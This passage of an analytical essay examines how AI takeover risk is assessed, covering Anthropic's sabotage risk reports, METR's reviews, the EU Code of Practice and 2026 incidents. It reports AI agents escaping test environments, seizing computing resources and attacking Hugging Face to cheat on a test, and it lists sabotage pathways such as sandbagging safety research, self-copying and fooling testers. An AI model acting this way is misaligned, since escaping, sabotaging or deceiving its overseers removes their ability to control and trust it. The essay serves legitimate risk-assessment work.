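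Anthropic has published more of its reasoning than most developers. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of its models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that they had considered nine pathways. METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the argument.

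Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 considered eight pathways. The news site SOFX lists all eight, including quietly poor work on safety research, unauthorised copies running inside the company and manipulation of government decisions. But the report begins by arguing more generally that experience with earlier models gives little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests of Opus 4.6 found none, and that the model was not capable enough to undermine those tests.

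These general claims matter more for completeness than the pathways do. In the four-leaf example, they are about leaf M, which appears in every cut set. If the model has no dangerous goals, it won't pursue them by a route that Anthropic forgot to list. An argument that a particular pathway is blocked doesn't cover unlisted routes. But the general claims depend on the model being unable to fool its testers, so they weaken as models become more capable.

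Anthropic has also had to narrow its claims to what its evidence could support. Three days after publishing a risk update for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it clarified that some passages applied only to problems similar to those it had already found in that model, "not all future alignment risks". According to the changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company had also run test attacks on only one key component of its monitoring system.

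Outside reviewers can find missing routes as well as weak evidence. METR received an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report, and in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence generally clear, though in places it wanted more analysis. It was more critical of a section in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) about AI taking over AI research, judging that the section did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that the section omitted the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. An argument that full automation was still some way off would not have covered that route.

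Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low". In the same report, the company disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its safeguards against misuse in chemistry and biology. The gap was unrelated to takeover, but it is direct evidence that a developer's account of its own safeguards can be wrong for a long time. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to ask for an outside review of the August report and had not used it.

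A single company's report is also hard to compare with its competitors' reports. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), one outside team assessed the risk of rogue deployments, meaning AI agents running without permission, inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using the same assessors makes it easier to see whether differences come from the companies or from the method, but anything the assessors left out would affect all four results.

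Measure 3.3 of the EU's Code of Practice now requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues note that the Code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on any. A developer might therefore satisfy the wording with a short list of scenarios.

A lower bound is of limited use to a regulator. If the regulator will accept a risk of up to 0.1 per cent, a sound lower bound of 0.2 per cent shows that a system is too dangerous, but a lower bound of 0.05 per cent does not show that it is acceptable, because the missing routes might add more than another 0.05 per cent. A developer seeking approval would need an upper bound, so it would have to defend the completeness of its list of routes or add an allowance for those it might have missed.

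### What the 2026 incidents can test

AI analysts can learn from the 2026 incidents in which agents left their test environments, as reactor analysts did from Three Mile Island. The best documented is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) records that Anthropic's August report also cites recent cyber incidents inside the company.

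These incidents are strong evidence about what is possible, because one case is enough to refute a claim of inability, however many earlier tests supported it. In July, agents gained some control of computing resources both inside and outside their developer's organization, so analysts can no longer treat leaves A and B as out of reach for systems of that kind.

They reveal much less about probabilities. To estimate how often agents break out, an analyst would need to know how many comparable runs ended without a breakout. Jackson and colleagues found that near misses involving AI are poorly documented, and participants in their workshop raised concerns that developers highlight good results and do not report failures.

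The fact that people regained control is also limited evidence that they would do so again. Even if staff had stopped the agents in five out of five such incidents, the true chance of failing to stop them could still be as high as 45 per cent, because five successes in a row would then happen about 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵). The agents in July also made little effort to hide from human investigators, so their capture is weak evidence about leaf C for a system that was trying to stay hidden.

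Analysts can use the incidents to check the lists they published beforehand. Anthropic's eight pathways from February 2026 included a model copying itself to outside servers and unauthorised deployments inside the company, but none described agents attacking another company to cheat on a test. The omission wasn't necessarily an error, because Anthropic was listing routes to catastrophe for its own model. Still, it resembles Three Mile Island, where the study included the general type of accident but not the particular sequence. With hindsight, almost any incident will fit a broad enough category, so analysts should decide in advance what counts as a match.

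Ord and colleagues suggest a stricter test. If a model of a catastrophe also predicts how often smaller disasters happen, analysts can compare those predictions with the record. A model of AI takeover could predict how often agents will breach their isolation in the next thousand test runs, and how long staff will take to notice. If breaches were ten times as common as predicted, analysts would also need to revise their estimate for the catastrophe. A good match would be less informative, because agents that concealed their breaches would keep them out of the record.

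Lewis and colleagues recommended that analysts apply the same kind of analysis as the original study to each possible precursor of a major accident and have others review the result. For the July incident, that would mean working out what else would have had to go wrong for OpenAI's staff to lose control permanently, and checking whether any of it has happened elsewhere.
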